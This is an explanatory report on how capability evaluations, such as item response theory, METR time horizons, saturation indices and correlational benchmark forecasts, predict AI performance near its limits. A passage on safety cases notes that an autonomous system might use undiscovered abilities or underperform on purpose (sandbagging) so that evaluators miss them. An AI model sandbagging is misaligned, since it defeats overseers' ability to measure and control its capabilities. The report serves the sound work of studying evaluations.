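# How capability evaluations predict AI system behaviour near its performance limits

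## What is forecast, and from what evidence

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, score its attempts and report a result, most often the percentage of tasks it solved. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that people can compare different systems. Most systems in this field are large language models, which learn from text and produce text, or agents, which combine a language model with software for running code and using other tools.

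Regulators and developers use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, and firms use them to decide which jobs to give it. These decisions depend on how the system will perform on tasks that nobody has tested yet. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) therefore treats prediction as a core part of evaluation, since calling a system fit for a purpose means predicting acceptable results on future tasks. Testing everything in advance is impractical because the number of test cases needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways in which tasks can vary. Results are easy to predict on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for a system, but difficult to predict on tasks in between, where it succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

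### Capability, performance and limits

Performance is how well a system is expected to do on a particular task, such as the share of trials in which it solves a given maze. A capability is an underlying property of the system that explains its performance across tasks. Burden's example is the largest maze that a system can reliably solve.

A high-jumper's results can show the difference between performance and ability. If she cleared 80% of her jumps last season, that percentage measures her performance, which depends on where the officials set the bar. If they had set it lower, the percentage would have been higher without her jumping any better. Now suppose her coach knows that she clears 1.70 m about 95% of the time, 1.85 m half the time and 1.96 m one time in ten. These figures describe her ability, and the coach can use them to forecast her chances at a height she has never tried.

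They also mark two kinds of limit. A capability limit is the task difficulty at which a system's success rate falls to a stated low level. If that level is 10%, the jumper's capability limit is 1.96 m. A reliability limit is the task difficulty or length beyond which a system no longer succeeds at a required high rate. If that rate is 95%, her reliability limit is 1.70 m. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar division with two thresholds. One marks off tasks with a success probability near zero, the other marks off tasks that a model solves dependably, and outcomes on the tasks in between are highly variable.

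A performance limit belongs to a whole system in a particular setting. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a test's settings, tools and computing budget as part of what a capability claim is about. The harness is the software around a model in a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and limits. Changing the harness can move the system's performance limit even if the model stays the same.

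A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to its maximum that they no longer distinguish the strongest systems. Two systems that both score 99% may still differ a good deal in capability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites an analysis that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

### Two forecasting questions

Two examples from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrate different kinds of forecast. A company about to pay for a large training run wants to predict the finished model's score, usually averaged over many tasks, from the amount of computation, data and parameters that go into it. Passengers setting off for the mountains in a self-driving car, in rain and fog, want to know whether the car will get them there, which requires predicting how a particular system will behave on an input it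 has not encountered.

A good answer to the company's question can be nearly useless to the passengers, because someone who knew only the average would give every trip the same odds. The same paper describes six imaginary driving systems that all have an expected performance of 62.5%. One gets worse as roads become more winding, and a simple curve with windingness as its only input predicts its results well. Another depends in the same way on fog. Two others fail in patterns that no simple function of windingness and fog captures.

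Benchmark extrapolation extends patterns in the scores of earlier systems. It is mostly used to forecast future systems, since it can start before the new system exists. A mechanistic measure is a quantity read from a model's internal computation and used to predict its behaviour. It requires a trained model but can take a different value for every input, so it is mostly used to predict how a given system will behave on new inputs. The difficulty of that prediction depends on whether the inputs are in-distribution or out-of-distribution. In-distribution inputs resemble those that developers used to train the model, or that forecasters used to fit the predictor. Out-of-distribution inputs differ from them systematically, so a pattern learned from the old inputs may not hold.

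### The evidence

A correlational forecast uses the evidence that is easiest to obtain, a table of published scores. It predicts one result from other results that have correlated with it across past systems. If models that did well on one mathematics test have always done well on another, a new model's score on the first helps predict its score on the second. This inference depends on the new model combining its abilities in roughly the way its predecessors did.

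A forecast can also be based on task demands, by comparing what a task requires with the system's measured level on each requirement. An overall success rate doesn't show how much success varies between kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own research work, estimates that agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that consisted of monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that serves models to users.

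Language models can also give different results on repeated attempts at the same task, so evaluators run each task several times. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, makes six independent runs per task. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent solved about a third of them in every run, another third in none, and the rest in some runs but not others. Agents with the same average near 50% can differ greatly in how reliably they repeat a success. An agent with a 50% chance on every attempt would, on average, solve one task in eight three times in a row, while an agent that always solved half the tasks and never solved the others would do so for half of them.

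A transcript is the full record of an attempt, including the model's messages, written reasoning and tool use. It can show differences that a pass/fail score leaves out, such as whether a model reached the right answer directly or after making and fixing a string of errors. The experiments in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* used only transcripts of correctly solved tasks, but those transcripts still contained information about how the models did on harder tasks.

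Gathering evidence from a model's internals requires access to the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers may look for a feature that influences the answer, or for a circuit, the part of the network's internal computation that produces a particular behaviour. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that understanding a mechanism and forecasting an outcome are separate aims, because a predictor can use entirely different inputs from the system's own and never model its mechanism. A mechanistic measure is therefore worth using in a forecast only if it improves the forecast.

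### The logistic success curve

Many of these methods use the same curve to connect a system's ability with its chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

Here p is the probability of success, and ability and difficulty are numbers on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The positive number a sets how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. In the high-jump example, ability is 185 cm, difficulty is the height of the bar, and a is 0.2 per centimetre. The last column of the table shows a second jumper's results, with the same ability and twice the value of a.

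| Height of bar | a(ability − difficulty), first jumper | Success, first jumper | Success, second jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | 3.0 | 95% | 99.8% |
| 185 cm | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 190 cm | −1.0 | 27% | 12% |
| 196 cm | −2.2 | 10% | 1% |
| 202 cm | −3.4 | 3% | 0.1% |

If the capability limit is the height cleared on 10% of attempts, the first jumper clears 27% of attempts six centimetres below that limit and 3% six centimetres above it. The second jumper's limits are much closer together. She clears 10% of attempts at about 190 cm and 95% at about 178 cm, so her coach could not have known from the 50% point alone where she becomes dependable.

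The numbers in the second column are logits, the logarithms of the odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale the curve becomes a straight line: logit(p) = a(ability − difficulty). The same gain in percentage points can correspond to different gains in odds. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The gains are almost the same in percentage points, 23 and 22, but the odds grew by a factor of about 2.9 for the shorter tasks and 3.6 for the longer ones.

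The logistic curve is used for convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), an analysis of mathematical puzzles, warns against reading the curve as a description of how a model's reasoning degrades. In that analysis, an exponential decline in success with human solving time ranked the models in much the same order as the logistic curve did. The two curves may still differ near the edges of the data, even where they agree in the middle.

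### Item response theory

The difficulty of a benchmark question can't be measured directly, and the question's failure rate is a poor substitute because it depends on which models attempted the question. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that difficulty should reflect the capability of the models that solved or failed the question, as well as how many failed.

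Item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, is a family of statistical models that estimate system ability and question difficulty together from right and wrong answers. The answers are arranged in a grid with one row per system and one column per question. Fitting the models means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. A logistic curve then uses these estimates to give the probability that a system will solve a question it has never attempted, provided that other systems have attempted it.

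*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes the three common versions. The one-parameter version gives each item only a difficulty, and all items share the same slope. The two-parameter version also gives each item its own slope, called its discrimination, which determines how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. The three-parameter version adds a floor for lucky guesses, c, so the probability of success is p = c + (1 − c) × the logistic curve. On a multiple-choice question with four options, c would be about 0.25, and a system whose ability equals the item's difficulty would succeed about 62.5% of the time.

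The best version depends on the data. On eight safety benchmarks, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that item discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, which ruled out a common slope. Adding the guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark, by a standard criterion. The paper also notes that the method has a weakness when applied to AI, because AI evaluations have many items but few models, whereas human test data usually cover thousands of people.

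Ability on this scale has no natural unit. A system at 1.5 is stronger than one at 1.2, but the numbers have meaning only within the fitted model. The research group Epoch AI accepts this in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number by applying the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

### The time horizon

METR replaced the learned difficulty with something familiar, the time a skilled person needs. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It does not measure how long the AI runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed experts on software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a logistic curve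 for each agent:

logit(p) = β(ln h − ln t)

In this formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q as h × exp(−logit(q)/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. The formula then gives a 95% horizon of about 4 minutes and a 10% horizon of about 26 hours.

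The 95% and 99% figures deserve much less trust than the other two. Kwa and colleagues did not have enough data to measure a 95% horizon with confidence, and METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

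METR (2026) estimates that even the 50% figure has had a historical error of about a factor of two in each direction. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. An update to the task suite in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

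### Measures of predictive quality

Squared error is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, usually averaged over many cases. It applies to forecasts of scores and abilities, and to forecasts of probabilities if a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower values are better, and squaring gives large misses extra weight.

Rank correlation compares two orderings, such as the predicted and actual order of several systems on a benchmark. It ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match, with 0 meaning no relation. If a forecaster swaps the top two of four systems and ranks the other two correctly, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8.

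AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to yes-or-no outcomes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and forecasts that rank every success above every failure give 1.

Suppose a forecaster gives four tasks success chances of 90%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the system solves only the first and third. There are four ways to pair a solved task with a failed one, and the solved task has the higher forecast in three of them, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. The mean squared error is 0.19. Halving all four forecasts leaves the AUC-ROC at 0.75 but raises the mean squared error to 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every task.

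## Telling a system's limit from a test's limit

When scores stop rising as models improve, or drop to zero as tasks get harder, the cause may be the system's limit or the test itself. Forecasters who mistake a test's limit for the system's will predict failure on tasks that the system can do.

The table lists six features of a test that can produce a false limit, with a check for each. One is the budget, the cap that evaluators usually set on how many tokens (words or parts of words) a language model may produce in one attempt.

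| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Faulty items | Have experts read the items that strong systems keep failing, and confirm that each has a solution the scoring accepts |
| Too few hard items | Compare the gaps between the top systems with the margin of error |
| Harness | Run the same model again with different tools and prompts |
| Token or time budget | Work out how long a correct answer is, and see where failed attempts stop |
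| Scoring rule | Read a sample of failed attempts, and rescore them under other reasonable rules |
| Too little effort spent drawing the ability out | Have a second team try to make the model succeed, with retries or extra training |

### Too few hard items

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and a system solves half of them. The usual normal approximation puts the 95% interval at p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/200), which runs from 43.1% to 56.9%. In logits, the scale of the logistic curve, the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.28, a width of 0.56. For a system that solves 97% of the items, the interval runs from 94.6% to 99.4%. This interval is narrower in percentage points but wider in logits, where it runs from 2.87 to 5.05, a width of about 2.2. On the logit scale, the score near the ceiling therefore gives an estimate of the system's ability that is about four times less precise.

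The second estimate rests on only six failures, so even the approximation is rough. It is also very sensitive to faulty items. If evaluators drop three of the six failed items as faulty, the system's estimated odds of success double, from about 32 to 1 to about 65 to 1. Dropping three of the first system's 100 failures would raise its odds by only 3%.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, solved more than 80% of the tasks in the suite METR uses to measure time horizons. Its estimated 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% interval reached up to about 60 hours because the suite had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The much longer tasks in its later update should produce more failures, which are needed to fit the curve.

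### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, used public leaderboards to look for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark stagnated instead of saturated if the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, since a new kind of model might still score higher.

Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and divides the gap by its standard error:

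R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues set m, the effective number of items, to the square root of the actual number so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. They count an index of 0.7 or more as high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

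The square root has a large effect on this count. Take a benchmark with 400 items on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 88%. With m = 20, the square root of 400, the standard error of the gap is 9.5 percentage points and the index is 0.84, which is high. With m = 400, the standard error is 2.1 points and the index is 0.03, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced the square root with the full number of items across their data, the benchmarks kept much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of nearly half.

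The formula also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling. Five models tied at 30% get the same index of 1 as five models tied at 99%. A high index is a good reason to stop using a benchmark to rank the leading models, but it can't show whether they have mastered the task.

Saturation affected 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those released within the past two years, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger test sets had lower saturation indices, but this partly follows from the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

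### Faulty items

Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or test questions that had leaked into training data. These benchmarks were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the quality problems.

An audit of individual items gives more direct evidence. In SWE-bench Verified, models must fix real software faults, and automated tests check each fix. OpenAI audited the benchmark in early 2026 and found, as Akhtar and colleagues recount, that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them.

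About 82 of the 500 problems have flawed tests. If those tests rejected every correct fix, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a plateau there would not be evidence of a limit in the systems. A model could still score higher if it had seen the expected fixes during training, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems. A model that has memorised the answers can therefore outscore a more capable one.

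### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported an apparent hard limit in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested these models on puzzles that an experimenter can make harder step by step without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping coloured checkers along a line and restacking blocks. The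 models had to list every move, and a simulator checked that each move was legal and that the last one reached the goal. The group analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed its main models up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero. The reasoning models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, but near that size they began to use fewer, even though they had most of their token allowance left. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not change the size at which the models failed. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models may face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

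#### Unsolvable puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised the most damaging objection by pointing out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat. The simulator had therefore marked models as failing on puzzles that cannot be solved. Shojaee and colleagues kept to fewer than six pairs in a revised version of their paper. They replied that most of the collapse came earlier, starting at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

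Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave solvable versions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, where the Apple group's models had failed at three pairs. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat were the hardest, because they have very few valid solutions. A forecaster who measured difficulty by the number of pairs would have predicted failure on the 100-pair puzzles, which were much easier for the model than those with four or five.

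#### Output length

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi test measured how much a model could write. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits in a 64,000-token budget, but a 13-disk solution does not fit. Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this argument and removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

The token budget can't explain a collapse at around 8 disks, because listing the 255 moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit, but suggests that they were cutting their answers short, and cites an output in which a model said it would stop to keep the list from getting too long. But the moves in a shortened list should still be correct, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error on 8-disk puzzles came at around move 40.

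Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether output length caused the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently at about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at 4 disks, often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking any rule. The experiment used only one model and ten attempts per size, so it can't place the limit exactly, but it makes output length an unlikely cause.

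Keeping the test well inside the budget also avoids the problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a test that uses only the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution at every size, and stops at 8 disks.

#### A program in place of a list

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy, though in few trials, and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the moves would have taken about 330,000.

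Writing a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi is a different task from listing the moves. The standard program is short and well known, so writing it shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can keep track of the disks through hundreds of moves. The Apple group had withheld tools for a similar reason, since it wanted to measure whether models could carry out the steps themselves. The two results support different forecasts. An agent that can run code will be able to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, while a model that has to follow a long procedure in text may fail at 8.

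The scoring of the block-stacking puzzle had a related flaw. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions could spend effort on shortening its solution for no extra credit.

#### The sharpness of the collapse

A sudden drop in a model's score can come from a small, constant error rate. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 73% of 5-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, 28% of 7-disk puzzles, 8% of 8-disk puzzles and 0.6% of 9-disk puzzles. Most of the drop comes from the number of moves, which roughly doubles with each disk.

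This explanation only partly fits the evidence. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves in any large puzzle. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves before its first mistake with 10 disks, and fewer than 50 with 12. Random token choice doesn't explain the collapse. When Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1 to always pick the most probable token, it collapsed at 8 disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9.

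*BeyondBench* (2025) attributes the difficulty to keeping track of the puzzle's state. In its tests, reasoning models usually set a problem up correctly and carried out many steps before going wrong, whereas ordinary models made mistakes near the start. The number of tokens a model produced did not correlate significantly with its accuracy (r = 0.12).

The fall in reasoning tokens is also hard to interpret. In the experiment with short requests, total token use fell on large puzzles partly because an early mistake ended the attempt. Average use per request fell too, but in the version with two copies of the model, token use stayed high while success was even lower. A drop in tokens may be a sign that a model is near its limit, but a model can also fail without one.

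#### Tests with newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. The models ranged from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the Apple group had also tested, to the newer Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. Success still dropped sharply on most puzzles, but the stronger models often kept succeeding at higher levels. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the third level. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level, while most of the others broke down from the third. No model did best on every puzzle, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the only one to solve a Rubik's Cube at the sixth level.

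These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Utsho and colleagues label any answer a "collapse" if their software could not read it or the model did not finish it within its budget. The label therefore doesn't distinguish between failing to solve the puzzle and failing to format the answer, the same kind of ambiguity that started the dispute. The test also left out the strongest models of late 2026.

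The evidence so far suggests that the test itself caused the River Crossing failures at six or more pairs, whereas the Tower of Hanoi failures at around 8 disks reflected a real limit of the 2025 models when they had to write out the moves themselves. Later results suggest that such limits move as models improve, and offer little evidence of a fixed barrier.

### Lower and upper bounds

Successes and failures provide different amounts of information about a system's capabilities. Solving a task shows that the system can do it, at least in the harness used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a lower bound on the system's capabilities. Evaluators still have to rule out a lucky guess, a memorised answer or a scoring error, and success in a test may not carry over to a different setting.

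Failing a test does not set an upper bound on what a model can do, because the same model may succeed with better tools, more attempts or further training. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from computer security. In the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, the OpenAI model GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data past the end of a program's allotted memory. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new harness, and its success rate rose to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

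That model is old, and the jump was unusually large. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that later systems, trained to act as agents, may depend less on special tools, though they call this very uncertain. They also say that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do.

Even with the harness fixed, a run of failures sets only a loose bound on a model's success rate. If a model fails all 25 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 11% at the 95% confidence level. If the capability limit is defined as a 10% success rate, concluding that the task is beyond the model would take 29 straight failures. More attempts tighten the bound, but they can't show how the model would perform with better tools.

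A failure is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the evidence is stronger when the test was more likely to bring out the ability if the model had it. That likelihood depends on how hard the evaluators tried. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. If their test would reveal the ability 80% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 8%. If it would reveal the ability only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 23%.

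The difference between a system's limit and a test's limit matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Many assume that a model that did not show a dangerous ability in testing probably can't cause harm with it. Barnett and Thiergart think this assumption could hold in principle for misuse by people, provided evaluators are better than any attacker at getting the model to succeed. Evaluators may have access to a version without safety training, or be able to train the model for the task. They lose much of this advantage if someone steals the model.

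The premise is weaker for a system acting on its own, because the system might use abilities that no evaluator had found. It might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra training may expose sandbagging if people can supply examples of the right answers, but not if the ability goes beyond what people know how to do.

Developers also use a model's failures on tests to argue that the next, somewhat stronger model will be safe. They look for a precursor, an easier ability they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and treat its absence as a safety margin. The margin disappears if both abilities appear together, as they might when a better harness improves the model at both.

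A danger is even harder to rule out when a model saturates the tests for it, because there are no failures to cite as evidence. Anthropic had relied on evaluations to show that its earlier models fell short of a high-risk capability level. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those evaluations, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said it could not.

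## Extrapolating from correlated benchmark scores

Correlational forecasts work because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) compared 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, and found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between tasks. These forecasts can be made for existing models or for models that do not exist yet.

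A forecast for a future model has five steps:

1. Build a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Reduce each row to a few numbers, the model's capability scores, which account for most of the differences between models.
3. Relate the capability scores to something known in advance, such as training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) or the release date.
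4. Fit a curve from capability scores to the target benchmark, using models that have already taken it. The curve has to level off, since no score can exceed 100%.
5. Estimate the future model's capability scores and read its expected result off the curve.

For an existing model, forecasters can skip the third step, because its results on other benchmarks already give its capability scores.

### Observational scaling laws

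A scaling law describes how performance changes with compute, data or model size. To find one, developers usually train several models of the same design at different sizes, which is expensive. Most public model families come in only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable fit. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined public models from many families instead. Families differ in how much ability they gain from the same compute, so the method places capability scores between compute and the target benchmark:

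B ≈ γ · S

S ≈ θ log C + ν

logit(E) ≈ β · S + α

S is the short list of one model's capability scores. In the first equation, B is the model's error rate on an ordinary benchmark and γ is the list of that benchmark's weights. In the second, C is training compute, and θ and ν differ between model families. In the third, E is the error rate on the target benchmark, and β and α are the same for every family, so forecasters can fit one curve to all the families.

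Ruan and colleagues calculated the capability scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then repeats this for sums uncorrelated with those already found. They analysed 77 models from 21 families, using benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

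The second and third equations together imply that, within a family, the logit of the target score is also linear in log compute. Ruan and colleagues use this to express any model's ability as the compute a model from Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match it. Suppose the logit of a Llama 2 model's accuracy rises by 2 for every tenfold increase in compute. If a Llama 2 model scores 50% (a logit of 0) and a model from another family scores 73% (a logit of 1) with the same compute, the second model performs like a Llama 2 model with about 3.2 times the compute.

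In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. They split the two groups at the training compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, about 8.4 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP). On four tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable, capability scores predicted results much more accurately than compute did. The group also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions matched the results well.

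There is less evidence on agents. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted overall scores on two agent benchmarks from simple tests of the underlying models, and programming tests were among the most important predictors. However, they held out only the top 10% of models to test the predictions: GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, and GPT-4 alone on the other.

### Compute or release date as the starting point

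Developers no longer disclose the training compute of most leading models, so forecasters often start from the release date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of predicting a benchmark score from compute or release date. Two predicted the score directly. The other four first predicted either the first principal component of models' scores on several benchmarks or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and then used that to predict the benchmark score.

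The comparison was a backtest, a trial on past data using only what was known at the time. It covered 38 models and six benchmarks, but counted errors only for models that were the best of their time. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
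| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute with either intermediate measure, perhaps because it reflects improvements in training methods as well as growth in compute. This ranking is uncertain because few models are the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months. The backtest also offers little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

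### Predicting from a sparse table

Principal component analysis needs an almost complete table of benchmark scores, but developers report different benchmarks when they announce models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23.3% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores.

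BenchPress first converts percentages to logits and puts every benchmark on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then predicts each missing entry as

overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + u · v

The offsets reflect how strong the model is in general and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be. The last term captures the model's particular strengths, using two numbers for the model (u) and two for the benchmark (v). To find these numbers, the method alternates between solving for the benchmarks' values with the models' values fixed and doing the reverse. Finally, it converts the result back to a percentage. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two numbers because a related method predicted hidden scores best with two dimensions and did worse with more.

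Predicting the hidden half of each model's scores from the other half gave a median error of 4.6 percentage points. That is a good result for such mixed data, since changing the harness alone can shift a score by more than 5 points. But an error of this size can matter a great deal near the top of a benchmark's scale. If a system's true score is 95%, a forecast of 90.4% implies a failure rate of 9.6%, almost double the true rate of 5%.

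A harder test involved predicting the scores of 27 models, using only the scores of models released before each one and a few of its own. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Zeng and Papailiopoulos count the known scores as predictions with zero error, which accounts for some of the improvement. If ten of a model's 25 scores are known, 40% of its errors are automatically zero.

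Predictions were worse for benchmarks with widely spread scores and for models with no similar model in the table. Removing every benchmark that correlated strongly with the target also made predictions worse, but removing all benchmarks on the same subject as the target made no measurable difference. A forecaster should therefore choose benchmarks by how closely their scores have followed the target's, even if they test something else. Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined several such warning signs with how much the prediction methods disagreed to estimate which forecasts were most reliable. The fifth they rated most reliable had a median error of 1.83 points.

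GPT-5.5 also predicted scores from five similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when given the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.70 without them. Some of its advantage may have come from published results in its training data, which would not help with a new model.

### The main capability score

In both tables, one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a single dimension, plus a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. It can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. A forecaster extends the trend in the best index value to a future date, then uses the target benchmark's difficulty and slope to convert that value into a predicted score.

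A single index value does not show where a model is strong or weak. Zeng and Papailiopoulos recount that Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second pattern in the index's data, which depended on which company had built the model. Two models from different companies with the same index value are therefore likely to score differently on benchmarks that favour one company's models.

Kearns questions whether the main dimension measures ability at all. In his BIG-Bench Hard data, a standard factor model, which explains correlated scores by a few hidden causes, attributed 72% of the shared variance to one factor. He regards this factor as largely a stand-in for model size, although size explained slightly less than half of its variation (R² = 0.47).

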